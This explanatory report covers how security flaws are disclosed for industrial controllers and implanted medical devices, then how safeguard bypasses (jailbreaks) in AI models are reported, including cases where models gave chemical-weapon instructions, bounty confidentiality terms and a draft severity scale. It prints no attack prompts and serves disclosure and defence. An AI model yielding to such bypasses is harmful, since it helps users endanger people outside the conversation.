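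A wrong score matters most when an operator uses it to decide what to do first. Scoring Rockwell's flaw 9.8 instead of 10.0 wouldn't affect that decision, but rating a critical flaw as moderate could delay work on it by months. Even a correct score does not predict attacks. According to SecurityWeek, CVE-2021-22681 was the only Rockwell product flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026. An operator with one maintenance day a year may learn more from that catalogue, and from checking which controllers an outsider can reach, than from the score alone.

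### From the advisory to the plant

CISA's advisory on the Rockwell flaw is number ICSA-21-056-03. The letters stand for "industrial control systems advisory", 21 is the year, 056 is the 56th day of that year (February 25), and 03 means the third advisory in that day's series. When CISA revises an advisory, it keeps the number and adds "Update A", then "Update B". The list that CISA (2026) emailed to subscribers on September 3 had ten entries, including updates to advisories from June and July.

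CERT@VDE, the German coordinator, plays a similar role for the manufacturers it works with. Its advisory VDE-2022-027 covers a family of Festo controllers and lists the model numbers, firmware versions, possible consequences and Festo's reference number. CERT@VDE (2022) published it in July 2022 and was still updating it in July 2025.

The same flaw can therefore appear in several advisories, which aren't always published at the same time. In November 2022, Festo announced that some of its manuals didn't describe all the functions that people could reach over a network. The solution was to improve the manuals. CISA's *Festo Firmware* (2022) covers this announcement, but its number, ICSA-26-015-02, corresponds to January 15, 2026. Someone who relied only on CISA would have learned more than three years late which ports to block.

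Copies can also fall out of date. Since January 10, 2023, CISA has not updated its advisories on Siemens products after first publishing them. CISA's *Siemens SIMATIC RTLS Locating Manager* directs readers to Siemens for anything newer. A Siemens patch, a longer list of affected models or a correction to the advice may therefore never appear on the page that an operator saved. Rockwell's customers could have had the same problem in 2021, because Rockwell added the proxy device in May, after CISA's Update A came out in March.

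Staff at a plant with thousands of devices from dozens of manufacturers can't realistically compare every advisory with their equipment by hand. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format that lets software do it. A CSAF file describes the document itself, lists products and versions in a structured form, and gives the affected products and available remedies for each flaw. The format has separate labels for vendor fixes, workarounds and mitigations, and for flaws with no fix available or no fix planned. Software can download new files, compare them with the plant's inventory and alert the engineer responsible for a matching device.

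The comparison depends on accurate data in both the advisory and the plant's inventory. The CISA file for the Rockwell advisory carries a warning that it came from unstructured data and may contain errors. The original text also has errors. Its list of affected products includes the DriveLogix 5730 and the DriveLogix 1794-L34, but its list of defences has a DriveLogix 5370 and a FlexLogix 1794-L34. An engineer would probably guess that these are the same products, but a program that looks for exact matches could miss them. The plant's inventory may be less accurate still, particularly if nobody recorded a controller that a contractor installed 15 years ago.

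A machine-readable advisory that lists version 27 of Mitsubishi's firmware as fixed is accurate, but on its own it could lead software to recommend an upgrade that owners of older units can't install. The publisher also has to state that no fix is available for those units and describe the mitigations. When a product has no patch, a machine-readable advisory needs at least as much care as a written one, because fewer people will read the explanation.

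Rockwell also offers its advisory in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange format, or VEX. A VEX statement records whether a product is affected by a known flaw, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. It doesn't record whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. A manufacturer that lists a product as "not affected" should give a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code or that an attacker can't reach that code. For an affected product, the statement should include what the owner can do.

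A "not affected" statement can save operators a lot of work, since they don't have to stop a plant or test a firewall rule for a flaw that poses no danger to them. But they have to trust the manufacturer's analysis, and an error in it may leave them exposed with no reason to check. A missing statement is also easy to misread, because it may mean either that the product is safe or that nobody has looked.

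### When the flaw is in code that other products contain

VEX is most useful for flaws in shared components. lwIP, for example, is a free program that lets small devices communicate over the internet. It needs very little memory, so manufacturers have built it into many kinds of equipment, and owners usually have no way of knowing it is there.

On October 6, 2026, CISA published an advisory about the part of lwIP that sends email. JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026), from Japan's public vulnerability database, lists the advisory as "Savannah lwIP SMTP client". Savannah is a website that has long hosted lwIP's development. An engineer who searches for a controller by name won't find this advisory, even if the controller contains the flawed code.

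An earlier lwIP flaw, CVE-2026-8836, shows how a fix can stall. It was in code that handles SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8836* warns that it might let a remote attacker take over a device. On May 19, 2026, Arunesh (2026) opened a report about the flaw for a software package that includes its own copy of lwIP. Raphael Groner replied the same day that lwIP's developers had already fixed it, but listed separating lwIP from the package and applying the patches as work still to do.

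Patching an industrial controller takes more steps. The company that makes its processor may supply lwIP in a software development kit, and the controller's manufacturer may then modify lwIP. After lwIP's developers release a fix, the processor company has to update the kit. The manufacturer then has to move its changes to the new version, test the firmware and release it, and the operator has to find a time to install it. If the processor company or the manufacturer no longer supports the product, the fix won't reach the operator. Makers of derivative AI models face a similar task when the original model's developer releases a fixed version.

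CISA's advisory *Multiple Embedded TCP/IP Stacks* covered AMNESIA:33, a group of flaws in several free programs similar to lwIP. It warned that these programs might also exist as forks, which are copies that other developers had changed. CISA published the advisory to give early notice and basic defences, which operators could use before finding out which devices contained the code.

BeyondMachines' *Multiple critical vulnerabilities reported in Festo industrial controllers* reports that Festo decided to leave some flaws in its CECC controllers unfixed until its "next hardware generation release". One of them, CVE-2018-0739, is in the OpenSSL encryption library, whose developers fixed it in March 2018. More than seven years later, CISA was telling owners of the controllers how to protect themselves from it.

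Shared components also account for many of the flaws that attackers use in other equipment. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026) summarised Eclypsium's study of 373 advisories issued by 23 makers of network equipment over five weeks. Of the 38 advisories that fixed flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 33 concerned third-party components. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and its components. It studied firewalls and similar machines, not industrial controllers. Makers of network equipment release updates far more often than makers of controllers do, so the wait for a patch is probably longer for industrial equipment.

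A manufacturer could use a VEX statement to tell operators whether a controller contains the vulnerable part of lwIP. But manufacturers have less reason to investigate products they no longer sell. Red Hat, for instance, concluded that CVE-2026-8836 affected none of its currently supported products, which leaves open whether it affects older ones. Unsupported controllers are also the least likely to get a patch. If nobody will check one, its owner is safest assuming that it has the flaw and isolating it.

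## Warning patients about flaws in implanted devices

A patient with a flawed pacemaker has fewer options than a plant operator with a flawed controller, who can put a firewall in front of the controller and plan to replace it. A pacemaker sends electrical pulses that stop the heart from beating too slowly, and some patients depend on it for nearly every beat. Replacing it requires surgery, which can cause infection. A doctor may be able to update its firmware, but the update can fail while the device is keeping the patient alive.

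Warnings can also harm patients by frightening them into unplugging a home transmitter or refusing an implant they need. Whoever writes a warning therefore has to weigh the danger of an attack, which is hard to estimate, against medical risks that doctors understand much better.

Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counted 18 FDA warnings about security flaws between June 2013 and January 2025. Menon classed all but one of the flaws as high severity, but the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from them. That is somewhat reassuring, but the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) acknowledges that devices may be unable to detect an attack, so a doctor could mistake one for an ordinary malfunction.

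### How the FDA's method works

The 2016 guidance describes how manufacturers should decide which flaws in devices already on sale need urgent action. It is not legally binding, though some of the reporting rules it explains are.

The manufacturer first assesses exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use the flaw. The FDA accepts that the probability of an attack is often very hard to estimate. A manufacturer may use a reasonable worst case or assume that an attack will happen. However, the FDA suggests using a scoring system such as CVSS, the scale CISA used for Rockwell's controllers. CVSS can also account for whether exploit code exists and whether there is a fix.

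Next, the manufacturer estimates how badly a successful attack could hurt the patient. The guidance offers a scale with five levels: negligible (temporary discomfort), minor (a temporary injury that needs no professional treatment), serious (an injury that needs professional treatment), critical (permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury) and catastrophic (death). The estimate covers only physical harm, which excludes the theft of medical records, although privacy laws may require the manufacturer to act on such a theft.

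The manufacturer then combines the two estimates on a grid. A flaw that is easy to exploit and could kill someone is an uncontrolled risk, which means the danger is unacceptable even with the defences already in place. A flaw that is hard to exploit and could cause only brief discomfort is a controlled risk. Many flaws fall between these extremes, but the FDA still wants the manufacturer to choose one of the two labels, because the label determines what happens next.

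If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can fix the flaw in a routine update and generally doesn't have to report it. If the risk is uncontrolled, federal rules require a report to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce this requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries connected with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it tells customers and users, identifies temporary compensating controls and plans a remedy.
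- Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix that reduces the risk to an acceptable level.
- It belongs to an organisation in which companies share information about flaws and attacks, and it sends its customer notices there.

In the 30-day notice, the manufacturer has to describe the flaw, its likely impact and any compensating controls. It also has to say that it is working to reduce the risk and will tell customers when a fix is available. Patients and hospitals should therefore hear about a serious flaw within a month, whether or not there is a patch. That deadline is shorter than the usual 45 or 90 days, and the finder does not have to negotiate it.

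The 60-day fix can also be a compensating control instead of a patch. Such a control can be a long-term solution if it makes the risk acceptable and doesn't endanger patients more than the flaw does. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer without a patch tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks. This controls the risk, but the manufacturer decides that the device can't stay disconnected permanently and releases a patch within 60 days. A notice counts as incomplete if it describes a danger without giving a way to reduce it to an acceptable level.

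The method relies heavily on the manufacturer's judgement, and a company has financial reasons to call a risk controlled. Medtronic, for example, had called the risk from its pacemaker programmers acceptable before it switched off their internet updates. The only direct consequence of missing the 30- or 60-day deadline is that the manufacturer loses its exemption from reporting, but the FDA can take enforcement action if the manufacturer leaves an uncontrolled risk without a remedy.

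### Section 524B and the newer guidance

In December 2022, Congress turned part of this advice into law by adding section 524B to the main US statute on medical devices. The section took effect on March 29, 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It covers "cyber devices", which the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* describes as devices that can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to attack. The news service RAPS reports that a USB or serial port can be enough for a device to qualify.

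To get permission to sell such a device, a manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must also list the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components, according to the trade magazine 24x7. If someone finds another flaw in a shared program such as lwIP, the manufacturer can search these lists instead of examining every product. The law also requires patches on a regular schedule for known unacceptable flaws, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

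The FDA published guidance on these requirements in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the latest version makes security part of the manufacturer's quality management system, the procedures it follows from design and purchasing to improvements after sale. The 2016 guidance also remains in use. RAPS reports that under the newer guidance, changes to a device's authentication, encryption or update process may need FDA review before release. This could delay some security fixes, though the FDA typically does not review routine patches in advance.

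Section 524B does not apply to applications that manufacturers submitted before it took effect. Pacemakers often last ten years or more, so many patients will have older models for a long time. Installing a patch also carries a medical risk, which a better plan for releasing patches doesn't remove.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017, a year after MedSec and Muddy Waters publicised flaws in St. Jude's devices, St. Jude's new owner, Abbott, released a firmware update for its pacemakers. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes three flaws. A nearby attacker could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending commands, or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio. Some models sent patient information unencrypted. The attacks required a high level of skill, and no exploit code was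 public.

The update made the pacemaker require authorisation from any device that tried to communicate with it. Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) quoted the security expert Josh Corman as saying this was the first recall of its kind to affect implanted devices. "Recall" can be misleading here, because it includes corrections as well as removals. The FDA and Abbott advised against precautionary removal of pacemakers.

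The FDA's notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces, covered 465,000 devices in the US. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The notice included failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates, and the last column of the table applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

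| Possible failure | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases among 465,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker loses diagnostic data | None reported | – |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

Updating all of these pacemakers could have disabled about 14 of them, possibly more than attackers would have disabled without the update. But a pacemaker failure is less dangerous in a clinic, where staff can respond, than at home. The FDA recommended that doctors consider updating pacemaker-dependent patients' devices at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. It also told clinics to record each pacemaker's settings before the update so that staff could restore them.

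Because the risks of updating and of not updating were both small, the FDA asked doctors and patients to discuss the update at the next regular visit rather than telling everyone to have it. They were to consider the patient's preferences, the age of the device and how much the patient depended on it. Many doctors were poorly prepared for this conversation. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, the security engineer Stephanie Domas said that doctors were having to choose for the first time between leaving a security threat in place and using a fix that itself put patients at risk.

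Abbott declined to tell Fox Business how many patients had received the update. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The lack of failures is encouraging but doesn't show that the update was safer than Abbott had estimated, because even at Abbott's estimated rate of 0.003%, only about one pacemaker in 33,000 would stop working.

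By the worked model's measure, the patch had a reach of about 25% at that point. Some of the other 75% may have talked to their doctors and sensibly declined, while others may never have heard about the update. The study's figure doesn't separate the two groups, so the low reach doesn't prove the warning failed.

The FDA was firmer about Abbott's next update, for defibrillators, in April 2018, and recommended it for all eligible patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2018). As well as protecting against a possible attack, the update addressed a known medical danger. It made the defibrillator vibrate if its battery began to drain unusually fast, a fault that could prevent it from delivering a life-saving shock. Some older models couldn't accept the update, but Menon notes that there was an option to switch off their radio communication. Doing so blocks radio attacks but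 also ends remote monitoring.

### Defibrillators with no patch

On March 21, 2019, Medtronic, CISA and the FDA published warnings about Conexus, a radio system in many of Medtronic's implanted defibrillators. Conexus connects the implants to programming devices in clinics and monitors in patients' homes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA safety communication*. It had no encryption and did not check who was sending a command. CyberScoop reported that an attacker could read and change the implant's memory while its radio was active.

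Medtronic had no patch for the implants, but it had added controls to detect and respond to misuse of Conexus and was developing further defences. In the meantime, the FDA told patients to keep using their defibrillators and home monitors and advised against replacing an implant because of the flaw. It also told patients to use only monitors from their healthcare providers, and it told clinics to keep device programmers on well-managed networks.

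CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* (2019) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CISA scored Rockwell's controller flaw only slightly higher, and operators were supposed to take those controllers off the internet immediately. The score doesn't account for how much good the device does. An attacker had to be within radio range at the right moment, whereas a patient who gave up a defibrillator would be without its protection all the time.

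The advice about monitors and networks did little to stop an attacker standing nearby with their own radio equipment, and patients still faced a danger they couldn't remove. But they learned from the warning which precautions were worthwhile and which would do more harm than good. Without it, they might have heard about the flaw from a news report and disconnected their monitors. CISA last updated the advisory in April 2021, more than two years after publishing it, so the FDA's 60-day mark is a poor guide to how long such work takes.

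### Insulin pumps that had to be replaced

People wear insulin pumps outside the body, so replacing one doesn't require surgery. In June 2019, the FDA announced a recall of 11 models of Medtronic's MiniMed pumps because an attacker could change their settings remotely and no update could fix the problem. Too much insulin can cause fatally low blood sugar, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also be fatal.

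The remedy was a different pump. Menon lists what patients were supposed to do while waiting for it: keep the pump and any connected devices under their control, pay attention to alarms, check their glucose regularly and keep the pump's serial number private. Remote devices used the serial number to address a particular pump, so an attacker needed it too. Patients could take these steps immediately and without help, which made the warning much more useful than the one about Conexus.

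Some people with diabetes had sought out these old pumps because the flaw let home-made software send commands to the pump and adjust the insulin automatically, when few commercial products could do that. A more secure pump was less useful to them, and they didn't have to give up the old one when it was recalled. Unlike someone who wants a flawed AI model to misuse it, they were mainly putting themselves at risk.

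### A patient monitor with a hidden connection

The FDA still issues warnings and recalls over security flaws. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November 2026 a recall of widely used medical imaging software over a flaw that put patients' diagnostic records at risk.

On January 30, 2025, the agency warned about a bedside monitor that had no software patch at the time but that owners could disconnect. The monitor, which displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, was made by the Chinese company Contec and also sold by Epsimed under its own name. An attacker could take control of the monitor remotely, and the monitor sent patient data to an outside address once it was connected to the internet.

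The FDA told people who relied on the monitor's remote monitoring features to unplug it and find another device. Everyone else could keep using it at the bedside with the network cable unplugged and the wireless connection switched off. CISA called the hidden connection a backdoor, but Claroty argued that it was more likely an insecure design than a deliberate backdoor. Disconnecting the monitor was the right advice in either case, so the FDA did not have to wait for experts to agree on the manufacturer's motives.

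The table compares the four warnings.

| Device | Remedy at the time | Who gave the warning | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Jude pacemakers, 2017 | Firmware update at a clinic | Abbott wrote to doctors on August 28; the FDA and ICS-CERT told the public on August 29 | Keep the pacemaker and discuss the update at the next visit |
| Medtronic defibrillators, 2019 | None for the implants | Medtronic, CISA and the FDA on March 21 | Keep using the implant and home monitor |
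| MiniMed pumps, 2019 | A replacement pump | Medtronic and the FDA on June 27 | Protect the pump and its serial number until the replacement arrives |
| Contec monitors, 2025 | None | CISA and the FDA on January 30 | Disconnect the monitor, or stop using it if remote monitoring is essential |

Other authorities then passed the warnings on. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its *Medtronic security advisory* (2019) the day after Medtronic's bulletin about Conexus.

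Patients are likely to call their doctors as soon as they see a warning in the news. Abbott's letter gave doctors at most a day to prepare for these calls. A few more days would have helped, and the extra risk from a leak would probably have been small because the attack required skill and physical proximity. That much notice would be harder to justify for a flaw that anyone could exploit over the internet.

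### What patients want to know

Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, tested how people respond to such warnings in an online experiment with 2,666 American adults. They asked participants to imagine needing a pacemaker and to choose between one that connected to the internet and one that did not. The connected model allowed remote monitoring but carried a greater risk of cyberattack. They varied the source of the information, the health benefit, the likelihood of an attack and whether an attack could expose private data or cause physical injury.

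Two-thirds of participants chose the connected pacemaker. When asked what else they wanted to know, 77.6% said how they could reduce the risk of an attack, and 75.4% said the worst that could happen. More than half asked whether anyone else had assessed the device's security, and 47.6% wanted to know how the assessment was done. Only 7.4% said they needed no more information.

The notice that the FDA expects within 30 days covers much of this, since it describes the flaw's impact and any compensating controls. It doesn't have to mention an independent assessment, but CISA's 2017 pacemaker advisory reported that an outside security firm had verified the update.

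Thompson and colleagues then told participants to assume they had the connected pacemaker and someone had discovered a vulnerability in it. They could disable the internet connection at a short appointment, without surgery or cost, but would lose the benefits of remote monitoring. When an attack could expose only private data, 31.2% said they were likely to disconnect, compared with 52.7% when an attack could injure them. This supports the concern that a warning can lead patients to give up useful care, though participants were not considering switching off the pacemaker itself.

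The stated likelihood of an attack mattered too. Among participants told that the likelihood was low both before and after the discovery, 33.9% were inclined to disconnect, compared with 52.1% of those told it rose from low to high. The figure was 45.2% when the likelihood was uncertain both times, so many people seem to treat uncertainty as bad news. But when the likelihood went from low to uncertain, 38.7% were inclined to disconnect, which was not clearly different from the group told it stayed low.

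Some participants received a longer warning, modelled on real letters from the FDA and manufacturers, that described possible injuries and precautions in more detail. The extra detail had no clear overall effect on whether they wanted to disconnect. Long FDA notices gave participants slightly more confidence in the security information than a short notice from a doctor did. Participants who received long notices were also less likely to call the information incomplete (12.9% against 18.8%). However, there was some evidence that long FDA notices made people somewhat more likely to disconnect when the health benefit of staying connected was high.

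Naming the FDA or the manufacturer as the source of the disclosure, instead of the doctor alone, made no clear difference to participants' choices. Trust in their own doctors mattered much more. Of the quarter with the most trust, 76.7% had chosen the connected pacemaker, compared with 52.0% of the quarter with the least. Still, 61 participants said they distrusted the manufacturer after the disclosure, and some pointed out that companies have an interest in hiding flaws.

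The participants made hypothetical choices, and only 6% had a medical device of their own. People whose lives depend on an implant might be more frightened, or more reluctant to change anything. Participants who had rejected the connected pacemaker at the start were also asked about disconnecting it, and 82.1% of them said they were likely to, while 61.4% of those who had chosen it said they were unlikely to. The comparisons between differently worded warnings are therefore more reliable than the overall percentages.

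The FDA's 2021 advice on wording is consistent with most of these findings. The agency recommends plain language, a balanced account of risks and benefits, clear instructions and honesty about what is still unknown. Honesty about uncertainty may lead some patients to disconnect. But if doctors and regulators say without justification that the risk is low, they could lose the trust that makes patients follow later advice.

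There is less evidence about what doctors want. Thompson and colleagues point out that doctors have to explain these risks without specialist security training. Groups representing healthcare providers and patients have also complained that federal notices about flaws are hard to understand. A doctor with a few minutes for each patient probably needs to know who should have an update, who should wait and what to do if the update fails. The 2017 pacemaker notice answered most of these questions, although it left the final decision to doctors and patients.

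### Finding the people who have the device

A manufacturer usually knows the serial number of every implant it has sold. When a surgeon implants a pacemaker, the hospital sends the manufacturer the serial number and the names of the patient and doctor. US rules require manufacturers to track pacemakers and defibrillators so that they can find patients in an emergency. The patient also gets a card with the model and serial number.

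When a manufacturer discovers a flaw, it identifies the affected serial numbers and writes to the patients' doctors. Clinics then check their records and contact the patients. Boston Scientific used this process in March 2026 to correct a battery problem, not a security flaw, in its Accolade pacemakers. The American Hospital Association told clinicians to check model and serial numbers and install the new software during office visits. The FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* page records that the company wanted every affected pacemaker corrected before further use, a much stronger instruction than Abbott's patients received in 2017.

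National registries are another way to find patients. Denmark, for example, records pacemaker and defibrillator implants from all manufacturers in one registry. Such a registry can help if a clinic has closed or a patient has changed doctors. A registry that holds only anonymous data can be used to count the people who have a flawed device, but not to contact them.

These systems fail when the records are out of date. Patients move, change their names or stop attending check-ups, and US rules let them refuse to share their details for tracking. Even when a letter arrives, the patient has to make an appointment, and the clinic needs the time and equipment to install an update.

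Tracing is harder for equipment that patients or hospitals can resell. The Contec monitor was also sold under the Epsimed brand, so owners of an Epsimed monitor might not recognise a warning about Contec. When the FDA announced the MiniMed recall, Medtronic had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using the pumps and was working with distributors to find others. Medtronic and its distributors might not know who had a pump that its first owner had sold or given away.

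## Reporting channels and advisories for AI models

A manufacturer can usually trace a flawed pacemaker to a patient by its serial number, but nobody keeps such records for published model weights. Many reports about AI models stall long before anyone has to find out who has copies. Suppose a researcher finds a way to word requests that makes five companies' models explain how to produce a chemical weapon, and one of those models is open-weight. All five developers need to know, as do the companies that host the open-weight model and the people who run it.

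### Where a finder can send a report

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which accept reports only about their own products. The other eight cover any company's AI, but one, from the OECD, is a framework for governments and has no public form. The table shows the remaining seven.

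| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA's incident form | Security incidents | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
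| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC Repository | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | Yes | No |

Of the 12 systems, three allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to publication and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers actually publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. If the researcher in the example tells only one developer, the other four may never find out.

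Many AI researchers didn't know that developers had forms for reporting flaws, and even more didn't know about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed the model and where the finder was, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which affects how quickly everyone else has to act.

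### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a finder can fill in one form instead of several. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A finder who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities and can't continue, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30.

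FLARE-AI lets the finder of a flaw download the finished report and send it personally, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. It suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, then sends the report to their software or official email addresses. It can also convert the report to the format CERT/CC uses. CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face worked on the system, and several organisations have committed to connecting to it. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of unpublished flaws.

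Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports about flaws they had found before, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning for future work. A report about an open-weight model could therefore reach its developer and Hugging Face without reaching anyone who has built a derivative model. Since each recipient could leak a working bypass, a finder may want to send the full prompt to a few and a summary to the rest.

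Another proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, extends coordinated disclosure to problems other than security, such as bias. The developer publishes a model card, which describes what the model is for and what it should and shouldn't do. A finder then submits statistical evidence that the model behaves differently. A single screenshot is little evidence of how often an attack works, because a model can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. An independent panel settles disputes. Participants tried this process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024.

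### Confidentiality terms

Once a finder reaches a developer, the developer's terms may prevent a public notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe these terms from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found safeguard bypasses, often called jailbreaks, in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting bypasses.

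Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that pay for reports of bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any bypass, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and neither restriction has an end date.

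Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether someone who has signed may report the same bypass to another affected developer. In the example, the researcher could be unable to warn the other four companies or the hosts of the open-weight model. A researcher who refuses to sign has no safe way to report a weapons-related bypass to the developers, and some people post what they find on social media, where attackers can copy it.

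Longpre and colleagues recorded both companies as having a route to publication, probably because they looked at the companies' general forms for reporting security flaws, not the programmes for weapons-related bypasses.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and dangerous answers should stay confidential. They propose letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and letting them tell governments and other affected developers. The set period is essential for models with published weights, because a fix may never come.

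They also want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports year-round, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would then support publication and release statistics on how quickly companies fix bypasses. Their plan assumes developers can make repairs during the embargo. For an open-weight model, the clearinghouse would also have to notify hosting companies and model hubs.

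### What companies refuse to accept

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude safeguard bypasses from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a bypass that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but the report was very serious.

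Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that develop models, only 8% lacked a channel.

Of the eleven policies that mentioned safeguard bypasses, only three accepted reports of them. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker steals a model or reconstructs it from its answers. The numbers are small, but companies seem more willing to hear about flaws that hurt them or their customers than about flaws that help a user hurt someone else.

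Piao and colleagues found several reasons in the companies' policies. Google wrote that a bypass affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI wrote that some problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta wrote that some can't be reproduced consistently. Google has also argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers people to report them with the buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, they got no acknowledgement and had nowhere to describe how a bypass worked. They also dispute that fixes need long-term work, since some defences can block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples.

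Such defences are mostly useful for hosted models. The companies are right that they can't fix existing copies of published weights, but Rockwell couldn't fix its controllers either, and it still accepted the reports and told operators how to protect themselves. Google's point about the user's session is weaker, because a chemical weapon would harm people who had never used the model.

Anthropic has a more open programme for bypasses that make its hosted model Claude Fable 5 help with hacking. It set up the programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model within days of its launch over an alleged bypass. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Reporters can also tell other affected developers and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the weapons programme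 to outside pressure. Another possible reason is that defenders can patch software against a hacking technique, whereas instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous once they are public.

### Reporting a flaw in an open-weight model

Finders have less guidance when the developer has published the model's weights. Piao and colleagues classify Meta as one of nine companies that actively encourage reports about AI. Meta pays for some of these reports but excludes safeguard bypasses, the flaw that every open-weight model has. Hugging Face, also one of the nine, invites reports of threats that its policy doesn't list.

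None of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belongs to Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite reporting route, a finder has no assurance that any of the other four companies will handle a bypass under published terms. Besides a security email address, the finder needs to know whether the company considers the flaw its responsibility and when publication is acceptable.

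A finder who gets no answer can ask CERT/CC to look for the right contact. Each model on Hugging Face has a discussion page where anyone can post. A message there may reach the developer and some holders of the model quickly, but attackers can read it too, so the page is a poor place to post a working prompt.

### Who decides how serious a bypass is

Developers mostly grade the severity of reports themselves, using criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one company may treat a bypass as extremely serious while another barely reacts to it. A company that advertises how well its model withstands testing also has a reason to rate reports as less severe. In the dispute over access to Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a concerning bypass of the narrower kind that led to a harmful result. Outsiders had no agreed severity scale for checking the company's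 judgement or the government's.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for hacking-related bypasses, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score a bypass on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How much does it give attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
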